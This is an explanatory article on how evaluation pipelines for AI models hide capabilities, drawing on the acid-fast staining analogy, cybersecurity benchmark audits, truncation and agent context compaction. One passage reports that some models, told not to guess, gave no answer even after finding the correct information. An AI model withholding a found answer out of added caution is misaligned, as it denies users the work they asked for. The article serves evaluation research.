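# How AI evaluation pipelines can hide the property they are meant to measure, and how to detect and bound the loss

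## What an evaluation pipeline is, and how a preparation step can hide a result

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Someone gives the model a set of tasks, collects its outputs and turns them into a score, usually a percentage. To do this, software words each task, limits the length of the reply, searches the reply for an answer, marks that answer and averages the marks. The whole sequence is the evaluation pipeline. Every step has a practical purpose, but every step can also cause signal loss, which happens when the model has the property being tested but the processing removes the evidence of it. Signal loss lowers the score, and the score alone doesn't show that this has happened.

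Medical laboratories have known of a case of signal loss since at least the 1970s. It is a good first example because the thing that goes missing is a bacterium, which is either present in the tissue or absent.

### The stain and the solvent

Mycobacteria, a genus with an unusually waxy cell wall, cause tuberculosis and leprosy. They are called "acid-fast" because acid does not wash a dye out of them once it is inside the cell. The classic Ziehl-Neelsen stain relies on this resistance. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, the technician covers the specimen with a red dye and heats it until steam rises, which drives the dye into the bacteria. Acid alcohol then removes the red from everything that is not acid-fast, and a blue counterstain colours the background, so red rods on blue suggest mycobacteria.

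For a smear of sputum, that is nearly the whole job, but tissue needs more preparation. Cutting fresh tissue into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick would wreck it, so the laboratory first fixes it in formalin and soaks it in paraffin wax, which sets hard. The stains are water-based and paraffin does not dissolve in water, so the wax has to come out before the dye can get into the tissue. Laboratories usually remove it with xylene, an aggressive solvent, followed by alcohol. Marinho and Hanscheid (2023) write in *A simple heat-based alternative method for deparaffinization of histological sections* that xylene seems to damage the wall of a mycobacterium, which is itself rich in fats and keeps the dye in the bacterium.

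Marinho, Vieira and colleagues (2023), in *A novel and simple heat-based method eliminates the highly detrimental effect*, measured xylene's effect on the brightness of bacteria stained with auramine O, an acid-fast dye that glows under a fluorescence microscope. They examined bacteria in cultures and in tissue sections. Xylene lowered the fluorescence, with a moderate effect size (r = 0.33). They also compared xylene with a solvent-free method, which melts the wax and blows it off the slide with hot air. In tissue, the bacteria were far brighter after hot air than after xylene, a large effect (r = 0.85). Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance (P < .0001 for each).

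The r of 0.33 is a standardised measure of how clearly two sets of readings differ, where 0 means no difference. It does not mean that a third of the light disappeared. Marinho and Hanscheid report that median fluorescence can more than double when hot air replaces xylene, and that the bacilli (rod-shaped bacteria) became easier to find and seemed more numerous. However, they used infected animal tissue and were testing a method they had invented. Brightness is also only a proxy for what matters to a patient, which is whether the pathologist sees any bacilli. It could even understate the harm, because a comparison of visible bacilli leaves out those too faint to spot.

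*Acid fast / Auramine-rhodamine*, by Pernick, summarises the traditional account of why the stain works, which is that the fatty cell wall itself binds the dye. In the same experiments, Marinho and colleagues added dyes specific to DNA and RNA and found that the auramine glow fell in the same places. They concluded that auramine's target is probably nucleic acid inside the cell, and that an intact wall keeps the dye in. Hanscheid, one of the team, had argued for this view for years, so the finding is not an independent confirmation. If they are right, a slide treated with xylene can look clean while the bacterium and the material the dye was meant to colour are both still there, because the xylene has removed the means of seeing them.

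### Selective loss: the leprosy bacillus

Xylene harms some mycobacteria more than others. The leprosy bacillus has a thinner waxy coat than the tuberculosis bacillus and holds dye less firmly, so WebPath's *ZIEHL-NEELSEN STAIN FOR AFB* calls for gentler dewaxing and as little organic solvent as possible for leprosy. The damage also varies among leprosy bacilli. Harada's *The use of non-deparaffinized tissue sections for staining leprosy bacilli* (1976) reports that dewaxing with xylene and alcohols weakened their staining, especially in old, decrepit bacilli.

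*An unusual cause of lymphadenopathy* (Cassidy and Chapman, 2019) describes a 43-year-old man with a history of leprosy whose doctors biopsied his swollen lymph nodes to rule out a lymphoproliferative disorder such as lymphoma. The Ziehl-Neelsen stain was negative. Nothing on the slide suggested an error, but because of the man's history the pathologists tried again with the Fite stain, a variant that protects the bacteria during dewaxing, and saw numerous bacilli.

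Selective loss is signal loss that affects some kinds of case more than others. It does more damage than an even loss because it distorts comparisons. A laboratory that compared tuberculosis and leprosy by counting positive Ziehl-Neelsen slides would partly be measuring how well each bacillus withstands xylene.

### Protecting the specimen, skipping the step, changing the test

The Fite stain still uses xylene, but the technician mixes in peanut oil to limit how much of the solvent reaches the bacterial wall. Crothers, Laga and Solomon (2021), in *Clinical Performance of Mycobacterial Immunohistochemistry in Anatomic Pathology Specimens*, checked stains from routine diagnostic work against culture and molecular results. Ziehl-Neelsen had a sensitivity of 21%, meaning that it detected 21% of the cases that were positive on the reference tests. Fite-Faraco, a version of the Fite stain, had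 a sensitivity of 61%. Its specificity, the share of uninfected cases that a test correctly identifies as negative, was lower, at 84% compared with 92% for Ziehl-Neelsen.

By those figures, a negative slide can be weak evidence that a patient is uninfected. If the chance of infection is 50% before the test, a negative Ziehl-Neelsen result lowers it to about 46%, and a negative Fite-Faraco result lowers it to about 32%. The oil may not account for the whole difference, because the two protocols differ in other ways. Xylene also cannot explain all of Ziehl-Neelsen's low sensitivity of 21%. StatPearls gives the stain a sensitivity of up to 70% in lung tuberculosis, where the usual specimen is sputum and no wax is involved, but infections outside the lung also tend to involve fewer bacteria.

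A laboratory can also leave out the harmful step. Harada stained sections with the wax still in them, and bacilli that had not taken up the usual dye stained strongly. Marinho and Hanscheid removed the wax without solvent, using hot air from a household hairdryer for 20 minutes at roughly 72.5 °C. Their timing trials showed that a replacement step can also hide the result, since sections heated for only five minutes would not stain properly, and half an hour or more dimmed the bacteria again.

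The laboratory can instead look for something that the solvent doesn't remove. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect, and it doesn't need an intact wall. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing pathological diagnosis of tuberculosis*, ran PCR and an acid-fast stain on 1,050 wax-embedded specimens whose inflammation suggested tuberculosis. PCR was positive in 63.43% of them and the stain in 26.29%. The stain missed 415 of the 666 specimens positive by PCR. The PCR samples had also gone through xylene, but they still contained enough bacterial DNA for PCR to detect, and the stain can't show DNA.

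PCR also missed some mycobacteria. Twenty-five specimens were positive on the stain but negative by PCR. The team identified the species in 16 of these, and four held other mycobacteria, which a test for tuberculosis DNA is not designed to detect. Bone was harder to test because laboratories often soften it with strong acid, which damages both the bacterial wall and the DNA. Changing the test helps only if the preparation preserves what the new test detects. Nobody can grow bacteria from formalin-fixed tissue, so Hu and colleagues had no gold standard for checking either method. They therefore report positive rates and agreement, but do not calculate sensitivity.

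### The stages of an AI evaluation

The AI counterpart of the slide is usually a piece of text. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and limits on how much it may read or write count tokens too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking them, which lets people compare one model with another. People often talk of a benchmark score as though it belonged to the model, like a person's height. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, treat it as the output of nested functions:

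S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of questions and their reference answers. P is the prompt specification, which turns each question into the full prompt the model receives, with instructions, worked examples and a required format. I is inference, which runs model m on that prompt. It includes the token budget (the most text the model may produce) and any rule that stops the model early. E is extraction and scoring, in which an extractor finds the final answer in the response and a grader decides whether it counts as a success. A is aggregation, which averages the marks into S(m), the score of model m.

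Suppose the dataset contains a four-option question about which planet has the shortest year, and the reference answer is B, for Mercury. The prompt asks for a letter. The model writes two paragraphs of sound reasoning and concludes that the planet is Mercury, but never gives a letter. An extractor that looks for a standalone capital letter finds none, so the item is marked invalid and the grader gives it a zero, which counts toward the average. Each piece of software did what its programmer intended, but the pipeline recorded a model that can answer the question as one that can't. This is a false negative, a case that has the property but is recorded as lacking it.

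Suppose a model can solve 160 of the 200 questions in a test and gets no credit on the other 40. On 30 of the 160, it reaches the token budget before it gets to the answer, and on 10 more, the extractor cannot read its answer. The pipeline then reports a score of 120 out of 200, or 60%, for a model that can solve 80% of the questions.

### Noise and one-sided loss

Scores also vary by chance. A different 200 questions of the same kind would have been slightly easier or harder for the model, and many models choose their words partly at random. This variation, called noise, raises scores about as often as it lowers them, and it shrinks as the test grows. For a model with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error (the typical size of the variation) on 200 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. On 20,000 questions it is about 0.3 percentage points.

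Unlike sampling error, loss does not shrink as the number of questions grows. Let p be the share of tasks that the model can do and q the recovery rate, the share of true successes that the pipeline detects. With no false positives, the expected score is q × p. In the example, q is 120/160, or 0.75, and p is 0.8, so the expected score is 60%. With 20,000 questions it would still be 60%, but with a standard error of about a third of a percentage point. A larger test narrows the usual error bars around the wrong score, because they measure only sampling error.

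If q is the same for every model, the rankings stay correct. For example, if every model keeps three-quarters of its successes, models with true rates of 80% and 90% score 60% and 67.5%, which is the right order but slightly too close together. Selective loss can reverse the order. If the weaker model writes short answers in the expected format and loses nothing, while the stronger one reasons at length and keeps only three-quarters of its successes, the scores become 80% and 67.5%, and the weaker model ranks first. The leprosy example had the same problem, but there the cause was a thin coat rather than long answers. Selective loss also happens in practice. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, several faults affected only one of the ten models.

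### Why a later step cannot repair an earlier one

Information theory has an exact result about chains of processing, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the thing of interest, for instance whether a model has some capability. Let Y be a record that depends on X, such as the model's full responses, and let Z be something computed from Y alone, such as the extracted answers. Then Z holds no more information about X than Y does. In symbols, if X → Y → Z, then

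MI(X; Z) ≤ MI(X; Y)

MI stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, usually counted in bits. The arrows carry a condition: once Y is in hand, Z adds nothing about X. The proof takes a few lines. The information that Y and Z jointly hold about X splits up in two ways:

MI(X; Y) + MI(X; Z | Y) = MI(X; Z) + MI(X; Y | Z)

The bar means "given". The condition makes the second term on the left zero, so MI(X; Y) equals MI(X; Z) plus a quantity that cannot be negative. That quantity is the loss, and it is zero only when Z preserves all the information in Y about X.

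Suppose half the models in a batch have a certain capability, and the models' full responses show without error which half. The responses then carry one bit of information about each model's capability. If a processing step erases the evidence for half of the capable models, the resulting record carries only about 0.31 bits per model, a loss of more than two-thirds. Positive records are still as reliable as before, but a model with a negative record now has a one in three chance of being capable.

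No later step in an evaluation pipeline can therefore restore information that an earlier step removed. If the token budget cut a response off before the answer, neither a better grader nor more careful averaging will recover it. A grader could guess how the response would have ended, and the score would probably rise, but the guess would come from information already in the grader and would add no evidence about the model.

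The inequality needs careful handling, though, because evidence can survive one step and still be missed by the next. After the xylene step, the DNA was still on the slide, and PCR could detect it even though the stain could not. Similarly, the answer about Mercury is still in the text of the reply, and is lost only if the evaluator keeps the extracted letters and discards the text.

### Where the comparison with the laboratory breaks down

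Staining uses up a section of tissue, and a block of tissue yields only so many sections. Scoring doesn't use up text, so an evaluator who has stored the raw outputs can re-score them, which means applying a new extractor, grader or average, as often as necessary. Berriche and colleagues point out that re-scoring isolates the effect of the changed step exactly, since everything before it stays fixed. If the fault is in an earlier step, such as the prompt or the token budget, the evaluator has to re-generate the outputs by running the model again. The new outputs may also differ by chance, so the comparison is less clean, but it is possible as long as the model is available.

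Unlike a bacillus, which is in the tissue before anyone stains it, a capability appears in a transcript only when a prompt, a set of tools and enough room to work bring it out. Evaluators call the effort to bring it out elicitation. The early stages of a pipeline therefore help produce the evidence that the later stages process, and if the prompt is poor, there may be no evidence for the later stages to lose.

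Finally, a pipeline can push the result up or down, whereas xylene pushes it only down. (Staining as a whole can also produce false positives. StatPearls lists reused slides and bacilli carried over in the microscope's immersion oil among the causes.) On a four-option test, a model that guesses blindly on 40 questions it can't solve will get about 10 of them right. If f is the share of failures that the pipeline records as successes, the expected score is q × p + f × (1 − p), and the two errors can cancel. For example, if a model can solve 160 of 200 questions, and the pipeline loses 10 of those successes but lets 10 lucky guesses through, the score is the correct 80%, even though 20 of the 200 marks are wrong.

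## Deciding which losses matter before the run

Whether a model can solve a question depends on conditions that the examples so far left out, such as how much text the model may write, which tools it has and what form the answer must take. Until someone fixes those conditions, nobody can tell whether a step in the pipeline removed evidence or only applied the test. Before running anything, the evaluator should therefore write down the property to be measured, with these conditions, and check whether each step could remove the evidence for it.

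### Writing down the property

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring in advance. It also advises them to state what the definition leaves out, and to measure component skills separately so that these don't get mixed up with the main one. Many benchmarks don't start from such a precise definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness".

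Evaluators can agree that a benchmark measures "cybersecurity knowledge" and still disagree about which losses matter. In one task from CTI-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and must give the number of the underlying weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. One evaluator might use this task to find out whether a model can recognise the weakness when it can write as much as it needs. Another might want to know whether the model can fill in the weakness field of an automated security report in one reply of at most 4,096 tokens.

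Suppose the model correctly answers "cross-site scripting" but leaves out the number, CWE-79. The first evaluator counts this as a success, so an extractor that searches only for CWE numbers loses signal. The second counts it as a real failure, because the software that reads the report needs the number. If a sound analysis runs past 4,096 tokens, the two evaluators also disagree about whether the cut-off destroyed evidence. They would agree about a request that failed because the model provider's server was down, since neither property depends on the server.

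### Limits on text and format

Whether a token limit causes a loss depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 tasks within 4,096 tokens and another 90 if it may write up to 32,768. A run limited to 4,096 tokens gives a score of 60%, which measures the share of tasks solved within that limit without any loss. If the same score is meant to measure the share solved within 32,768 tokens, which is 78%, the run has a recovery rate of 300/390, or about 77%.

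*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a token budget that halts an agent partway through a task. If the benchmark is meant to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, the halt makes the score a poor measure. The score is sound if the benchmark is meant to measure one particular combination of model, software and budget, and the remaining doubt is whether the result carries over to other conditions.

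When a claim includes the condition "given enough text", it may be that nobody knows how much is enough. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on two simulated cyberattacks. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance kept rising with the logarithm of the computation spent, with no plateau in the range tested. On tasks like these, an evaluator can't report the most a model could do, only that it can do at least as much as it did at the largest budget tried.

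Evaluators also need to decide before the run whether formatting errors matter. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required structured output, such as JSON, for at least some items. Producing that output is a separate skill, and it matters a great deal if another program will read the result. But if the benchmark is about medicine or law, a misplaced bracket is weak evidence about what the model knows. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. Suppose that a model answers 410 of 500 questions correctly, and that 287 of those answers are in the required format. The model gets 82% of the questions right, but only 70% of its correct answers are formatted properly, so 57.4% of the questions get a correct, usable answer. Someone choosing a model for an automated system needs the 57.4%, but that figure underestimates the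 model's knowledge by almost 25 points.

### The same conditions for all, or the best from each

Evaluators disagree about how far to standardise the conditions in which models work. The case for standardising is strongest when the purpose is to compare models, because scores can depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If two models run in different scaffolds, a gap of that size between them could come entirely from the scaffolds.

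A fixed limit can also keep a test usable. AISI gives models a budget of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their cyber "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that they complete with 80% reliability. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the cap keeps results comparable, and without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

However, identical conditions don't suit all models and tasks equally. The International Network points out that an evaluator who uses a prompt that works badly on a model learns little about what the model could do with a suitable one. A fixed budget also runs out on the longest tasks first, as AISI notes, so it hides more of a model's ability on long tasks than on short ones. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested could complete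 the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, twelve times the cap AISI uses for its time horizons.

That kind of loss is dangerous in a safety assessment, because an attacker has no reason to keep to the evaluator's budget. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's AI code of practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise underestimation of capabilities and match what potential misusers could manage, for instance by adjusting computation, scaffolding and tools.

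Relaxing the conditions can also cause problems. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may be fitting the prompt to those particular questions. To prevent this, the International Network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb. On a 200-question benchmark, that might leave 50 questions for the final score. For a model with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error would then be about 5.7 percentage points, twice the error on all 200. Evaluators may also put more effort into some models than others, and a model that received a week of tuning will look better than an equally good one that received an afternoon.

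Whether to fix the budget and scaffold therefore depends on the claim. The evaluator should fix them to claim that one model is better than another under stated conditions, but has to relax them and keep looking for the capability to claim that a model can't do something dangerous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends grading every model the same way in both cases.

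### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The audit by Berriche and colleagues is the best measurement of how much these decisions matter. It covers eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. The team ran ten models: two proprietary models, four general models with downloadable weights, and four specialised in cybersecurity.

For each of eight benchmarks, one study compared the pipeline described in the documentation with the one in the released code. It checked nine configuration fields per benchmark, 72 in total, including the prompt template, the token budget and the extraction rule. The documentation and the code agreed on only 28. The documentation didn't specify 36 fields, and it conflicted with the code on the remaining 8. So 44 fields, or 61%, could not be reproduced from the documentation alone, and two careful people following the same instructions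 could easily build different tests.

The team identified 15 failure modes, recurring faults that can change a score without any change in the model's capability. They checked each of the eight benchmarks for all 15 and found 34 cases in 120 checks, with at least two in every benchmark. They then built a standardised pipeline that kept the questions and reference answers but made the other settings as consistent as the tasks allowed. This required them to decide what each benchmark was meant to measure. None was meant to test format compliance, so the new pipeline gave credit for a correct answer in any recognisable wording.

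After standardisation, average scores rose on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 32.9 percentage points. The largest rise was on CyberMetric, where scores ranged from 1.0% to 96.8% before standardisation and from 85.2% to 96.2% after it, so most of the original gap between the best and worst models came from the pipeline.

The rankings also changed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4, a general model, rose three to seven places on all eight. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, all four specialised models fell three to seven places. The rank correlation between the old and new orders (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for a complete reversal) was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

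The tenth model, GPT-5.4, is an exception only because of how the team counted. Its requests on SecEval had failed, giving it an original score of 0.3%, but the reported rank shift of zero fits only the repaired score of 81.4%. If the team had used the original score, GPT-5.4 would have moved from last place to first, and the count would be ten out of ten.

Chance in the selection of questions doesn't explain the large shifts in rank. The team redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and each of the 35 shifts of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. But they did not repeat the models' runs, so the analysis leaves out variation between runs. Exact ranks are also unreliable where scores are close. On SecBench, the top three standardised scores were 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%, with overlapping margins of error.

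### How far the audit's results extend

All eight benchmarks are about cybersecurity, where many answers have a rigid form, such as a catalogue number. This makes extraction faults easy to see and perhaps more common. Berriche and colleagues expect that mechanical faults, such as too-small budgets, may occur in other fields, but they did not test this.

The standardised pipeline also contains choices that reasonable people could make differently. The team lists four: using a language model to extract answers, counting unreadable answers as wrong, giving no partial credit, and scoring the text a model writes instead of the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. The last choice alone changed scores by up to 40.9 points, favouring some models and disadvantaging others. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a similar conflict on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods.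 The benchmark's own protocol compares the probabilities of the options, whereas a uniform pipeline extracted an answer from free text. Standardising a benchmark in this way can change which property it measures.

The "original" rankings also partly reflect choices made by Berriche and colleagues. SecBench's documentation specified only one of the nine fields, so they had to supply a prompt and an extractor before they could run it. Rank shifts on that benchmark therefore partly compare one set of their choices with another.

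GPT-5.4 judged the answers and was also one of the models under test, but this is less of a problem than it may seem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked the answers from every model except itself and agreed with 99.6% of GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 ranked first with either judge. Human annotators also checked GPT-5.4's verdicts on 120 deliberately difficult cases and found 113 correct.

The audit is strong evidence that pipeline choices can reorder models. It is weaker evidence that the new order is the true one.

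### Which losses stored outputs can undo

Once the evaluator knows which losses matter, the next step is to find out which ones could be repaired after the run. Re-scoring saved outputs takes little work, and a deterministic rule gives the same result each time. Re-generating the outputs requires another run and introduces chance variation. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero doesn't remove all of this variation, and a company may change a hosted model without changing its name.

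The table assumes that the evaluator has kept every full response and the mark for every item.

| Step | How the evidence goes missing | Can stored outputs restore it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | A wrong reference answer turns a correct response into an error | Yes | Correct the reference and re-score |
| Prompt | The model misunderstands the task or never gives an answer | No | Change the prompt and re-generate |
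| Access and tools | A request fails, or the model lacks a tool it needs | No | Repair the set-up and re-generate |
| Token budget and stop rules | The response ends before the answer | No | Relax the limit and re-generate |
| Extraction | The answer is in the response, but the extractor misses it | Yes | Change the extractor and re-score |
| Grading | The grader rejects a correct answer | Yes, if the grader's full input survives | Change the grader and re-score |
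| Averaging | The average leaves out items or combines them badly | Yes | Recompute from the item marks |

Saving a model's outputs often lets you detect a loss but not repair it. On CyberMetric, the saved responses showed that a confusing prompt had led four models off task, but none of the rejected responses contained an answer to recover.

Berriche and colleagues also estimated how much of the reordering came from generation and how much from extraction. They first applied one simple extractor to both the old and the new outputs, so that only the generated text differed. Then they kept the new outputs and changed only the extractor. On AthenaBench, the rank correlation was 0.34 when the outputs changed and 0.99 when the extractor changed, so re-scoring the old outputs would have missed nearly all of the problem. On SECURE, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.58, so extraction caused more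 of the reordering. Generation caused more than extraction on five of the eight benchmarks.

An evaluator with money for only one full run should therefore take the most care with the prompt, the tools and the limits, and try them on a few items first. Extraction and grading can be corrected later if the run saves enough data to redo them. For a multiple-choice test, that data may include the probabilities of the options, which can't be recovered from the written answer. For an agent that edits software, it includes the final state of the files, because a corrected test suite has to be run on them. Kirgis and colleagues would also keep the grader's input, its marking instructions and its decision, since the error may be in the grading.

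## Giving the model the task: prompts, context, access and tools

Before a model writes anything, the pipeline has worded the task, fitted it into the context window, sent it to a server and given the model its tools. Mistakes in any of these steps usually require a new run, but a short trial can reveal most of them.

### Prompts and templates

The prompt for CyberMetric, a test of 500 cybersecurity questions, ends with "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stands for the letter of the chosen option. Six of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested gave usable answers to this prompt, but the other four mostly did not. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 questions and Primus-Nemotron on 401. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, including the X, on 404, and Primus-Merged continued the instructions instead of answering on 343. The extractor found no letter from A to D in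 these replies, so the scorer marked them wrong.

Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, while the median for the unaffected models was 91.9%. The pipeline probably caused most of that gap, because the standardised scores fall within a much narrower range. But Foundation-Sec might be a weaker model anyway, so the gap does not exactly measure the placeholder's effect.

The damage also depended on the sampling setting. CyberMetric's paper specifies random sampling, but the released code in effect always picks the most likely token. With the same prompt, Primus-Merged scored 17.2% under the code's setting and 57.2% under the paper's. None of the six unaffected models' scores changed by more than 3 points.

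The prompt in SecEval, another of the audited benchmarks, asks for "the correct answers", but some of the questions read as if only one option were right. Of its 2,189 questions, 927 have several correct options, and the scorer gives credit only for the exact set. The eight models that gave readable answers to these 927 questions chose a single option on between 10.1% (Qwen3.6) and 33.0% (Gemma-4) of them. Gemma-4 was therefore certain to fail 306 questions, or 14% of the whole test.

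Berriche and colleagues attribute this to the conflicting wording, but that can't be the whole explanation. In their example, the question itself uses the plural "controls", and Gemma-4 still named only one of the two. A model that can identify only one correct option will also give one letter. Gemma-4 could have lost at most 14 points this way, and nobody knows how much of that the prompt caused.

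A low rate of invalid responses doesn't prove that the prompt works, because some template failures produce responses that still count as valid. On one task in the SECURE benchmark, Primus-Merged answered 950 of 1,072 questions with an explanation or a copy of the options. The extractor took the first option letter it found, which in a copied list is A.

An instruction can also stop a model from giving an answer it has found. AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, tells agents not to guess. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then gave no answer even when they had found the right information. An evaluator interested in caution might want that behaviour, but it lowers a score meant to measure research skill.

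Many wording changes matter much less. Epoch AI ran the open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, which reproduced four other benchmarks, reports that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others.

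A broken template usually looks different from these ordinary wording effects. One model's score collapses while similar models do well, and its replies are empty, repeat the instructions or keep giving the same letter. An evaluator who reads a few raw replies from each model will probably notice. Even for Primus-Merged, the least affected of the four models on CyberMetric, the chance that five randomly chosen replies would all look normal is about 0.3%. The evaluator can fix the prompt by describing the answer format without a literal placeholder and saying whether several options may be correct, and then re-generate the outputs. Every model should get the new prompt, including those that answered normally with the old one, or the comparison will be unfair.

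### Inputs cut to fit

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the reply usually has to fit into the same space. If a document is too long, the software must cut it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reserves room for the reply and then cuts the document from the end. Its developers acknowledge that this penalises models with short windows. Other pipelines remove the middle, or drop the start of a long conversation. If the cut applies to the whole prompt and not just the document, it can remove the question.

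This matters only when the answer was in the part that was removed. The task is then unsolvable, so a wrong answer is not evidence of how well the model reads.

A setting that nobody thought about may cut the input. In some early runs for *Mostly Reading* (2026), the evaluation's 512-token window cut every document from between 871 and 1,257 tokens to about 330, so the model had to answer questions after receiving only 26% to 38% of each document. The later runs used a 2,048-token window, which cut nothing.

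Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, separated the effect of losing the needed passage from the effect of having less text. One of the tests was BABILong, which scatters the sentences of a very short story (who went to which room, who picked up the milk) through unrelated prose from books. Arjmandi shortened 240 samples in two ways, either removing the middle regardless of content or removing only the unrelated prose. The table shows the share of correct answers with the full text and with a quarter of it.

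| Model | Full text | A quarter left, middle removed | A quarter left, story kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |

With the story intact, no model did worse on a quarter of the text than on all of it, and the two weaker models improved. With the middle removed, the whole story survived in fewer than 1% of samples. The remaining correct answers probably came from partial stories that still contained the decisive sentence, or from guesses, since the stories have only six locations. Removing the middle also shrank the gap between GPT-5.5 and Haiku from 72.5 points to 25, because the better model had more correct answers to lose.

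Keeping the relevant text doesn't always prevent a drop in score. On MRCR v2, where the model must reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation, Sonnet's score fell by 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1 even though the relevant turns were still there. Removing the middle of the conversation without regard to relevance lowered the score by 0.655.

Token counts are the best place to check for truncated input. If the provider reports clearly fewer input tokens than the evaluator sent, or if many items share the same maximum count, the input has been shortened. A sharp drop in scores above a certain document length is another warning. The safest remedy is to make the software stop with an error when an input doesn't fit, then enlarge the context window and rerun those items. If even the model's largest window is too small, the evaluator can check whether the passage supporting each reference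 answer was cut, and report the affected items separately.

### Long agent runs

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the history, which the model reads before acting again. During a long run, this history outgrows the context window or becomes too expensive to resend.

The simplest solution is to drop the oldest messages or old tool outputs. *Slipstream* (2026) calls such rules brittle, because a detail that seems incidental may become necessary much later. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares two gentler methods. Observation masking condenses tool results older than a set number of turns, but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions in full. Summarisation uses a language model to combine the older turns and the previous summary into a new summary, which replaces them. A detail missing from one summary can't reappear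 in the next unless the agent finds it again. Developers often call this kind of shortening compaction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (*CompAct-Bench*, 2026) tested how well agents continue a task after a summary replaces their history. They selected 200 web-search, programming and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about 10% of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had needed from that point.

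The agents finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of the failures would probably have happened with the full history too, since an agent that solves a task three times in a row can still fail the fourth time, and the action limit left no room for extra steps. The 43-point shortfall from 100% is therefore an upper estimate of how much the summaries lowered the average completion rate, under rather severe compression.

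Summarizing late rather than early lowered success on web searches from 52.9% to 34.6%, but raised it on programming tasks from 64.0% to 86.1%. A programming agent can find its progress again in the files it edited, but what a search agent has learned exists mostly in the history. Even without any history or summary, the programming agents finished 71.9% of tasks from the late starting point.

*You don't need long context* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It tested models on six benchmarks with progressively smaller context limits, and therefore more frequent summaries. The best closed models performed roughly as well as with their full histories, though they may have used more tokens per task. The two findings are compatible if agents can make up for lost details by repeating some work. The loss would then increase token use when the budget is generous and lower the score when it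 is tight.

Repeated work is also the most useful sign in the logs. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a computer terminal, describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length didn't fit the context budget. The software used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents redid finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more agents ran out of time. The same fault could occur in an evaluation, which would still produce a score and show no error message.

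More turns may also mean that an agent is doing useful extra work, so the evaluator has to check what the agent does just after each summary. If it repeats a search or reopens a question it had settled, the summary has probably lost something. Chen and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which a summary presented a tentative finding as settled and the agent stopped too early. To catch both, the evaluator should save every summary along with the history it replaced. Rerunning a sample of tasks with a larger context window, or with no summaries, then shows how much the summaries reduce performance.

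### Earlier reasoning left out of the history

Many models write out their reasoning before each action. The server typically keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold has to resend the whole conversation each time. If it sends back the actions and their results but not the reasoning, the model loses its stated reasons for those actions, along with any plans or tentative conclusions that appeared only in the reasoning.

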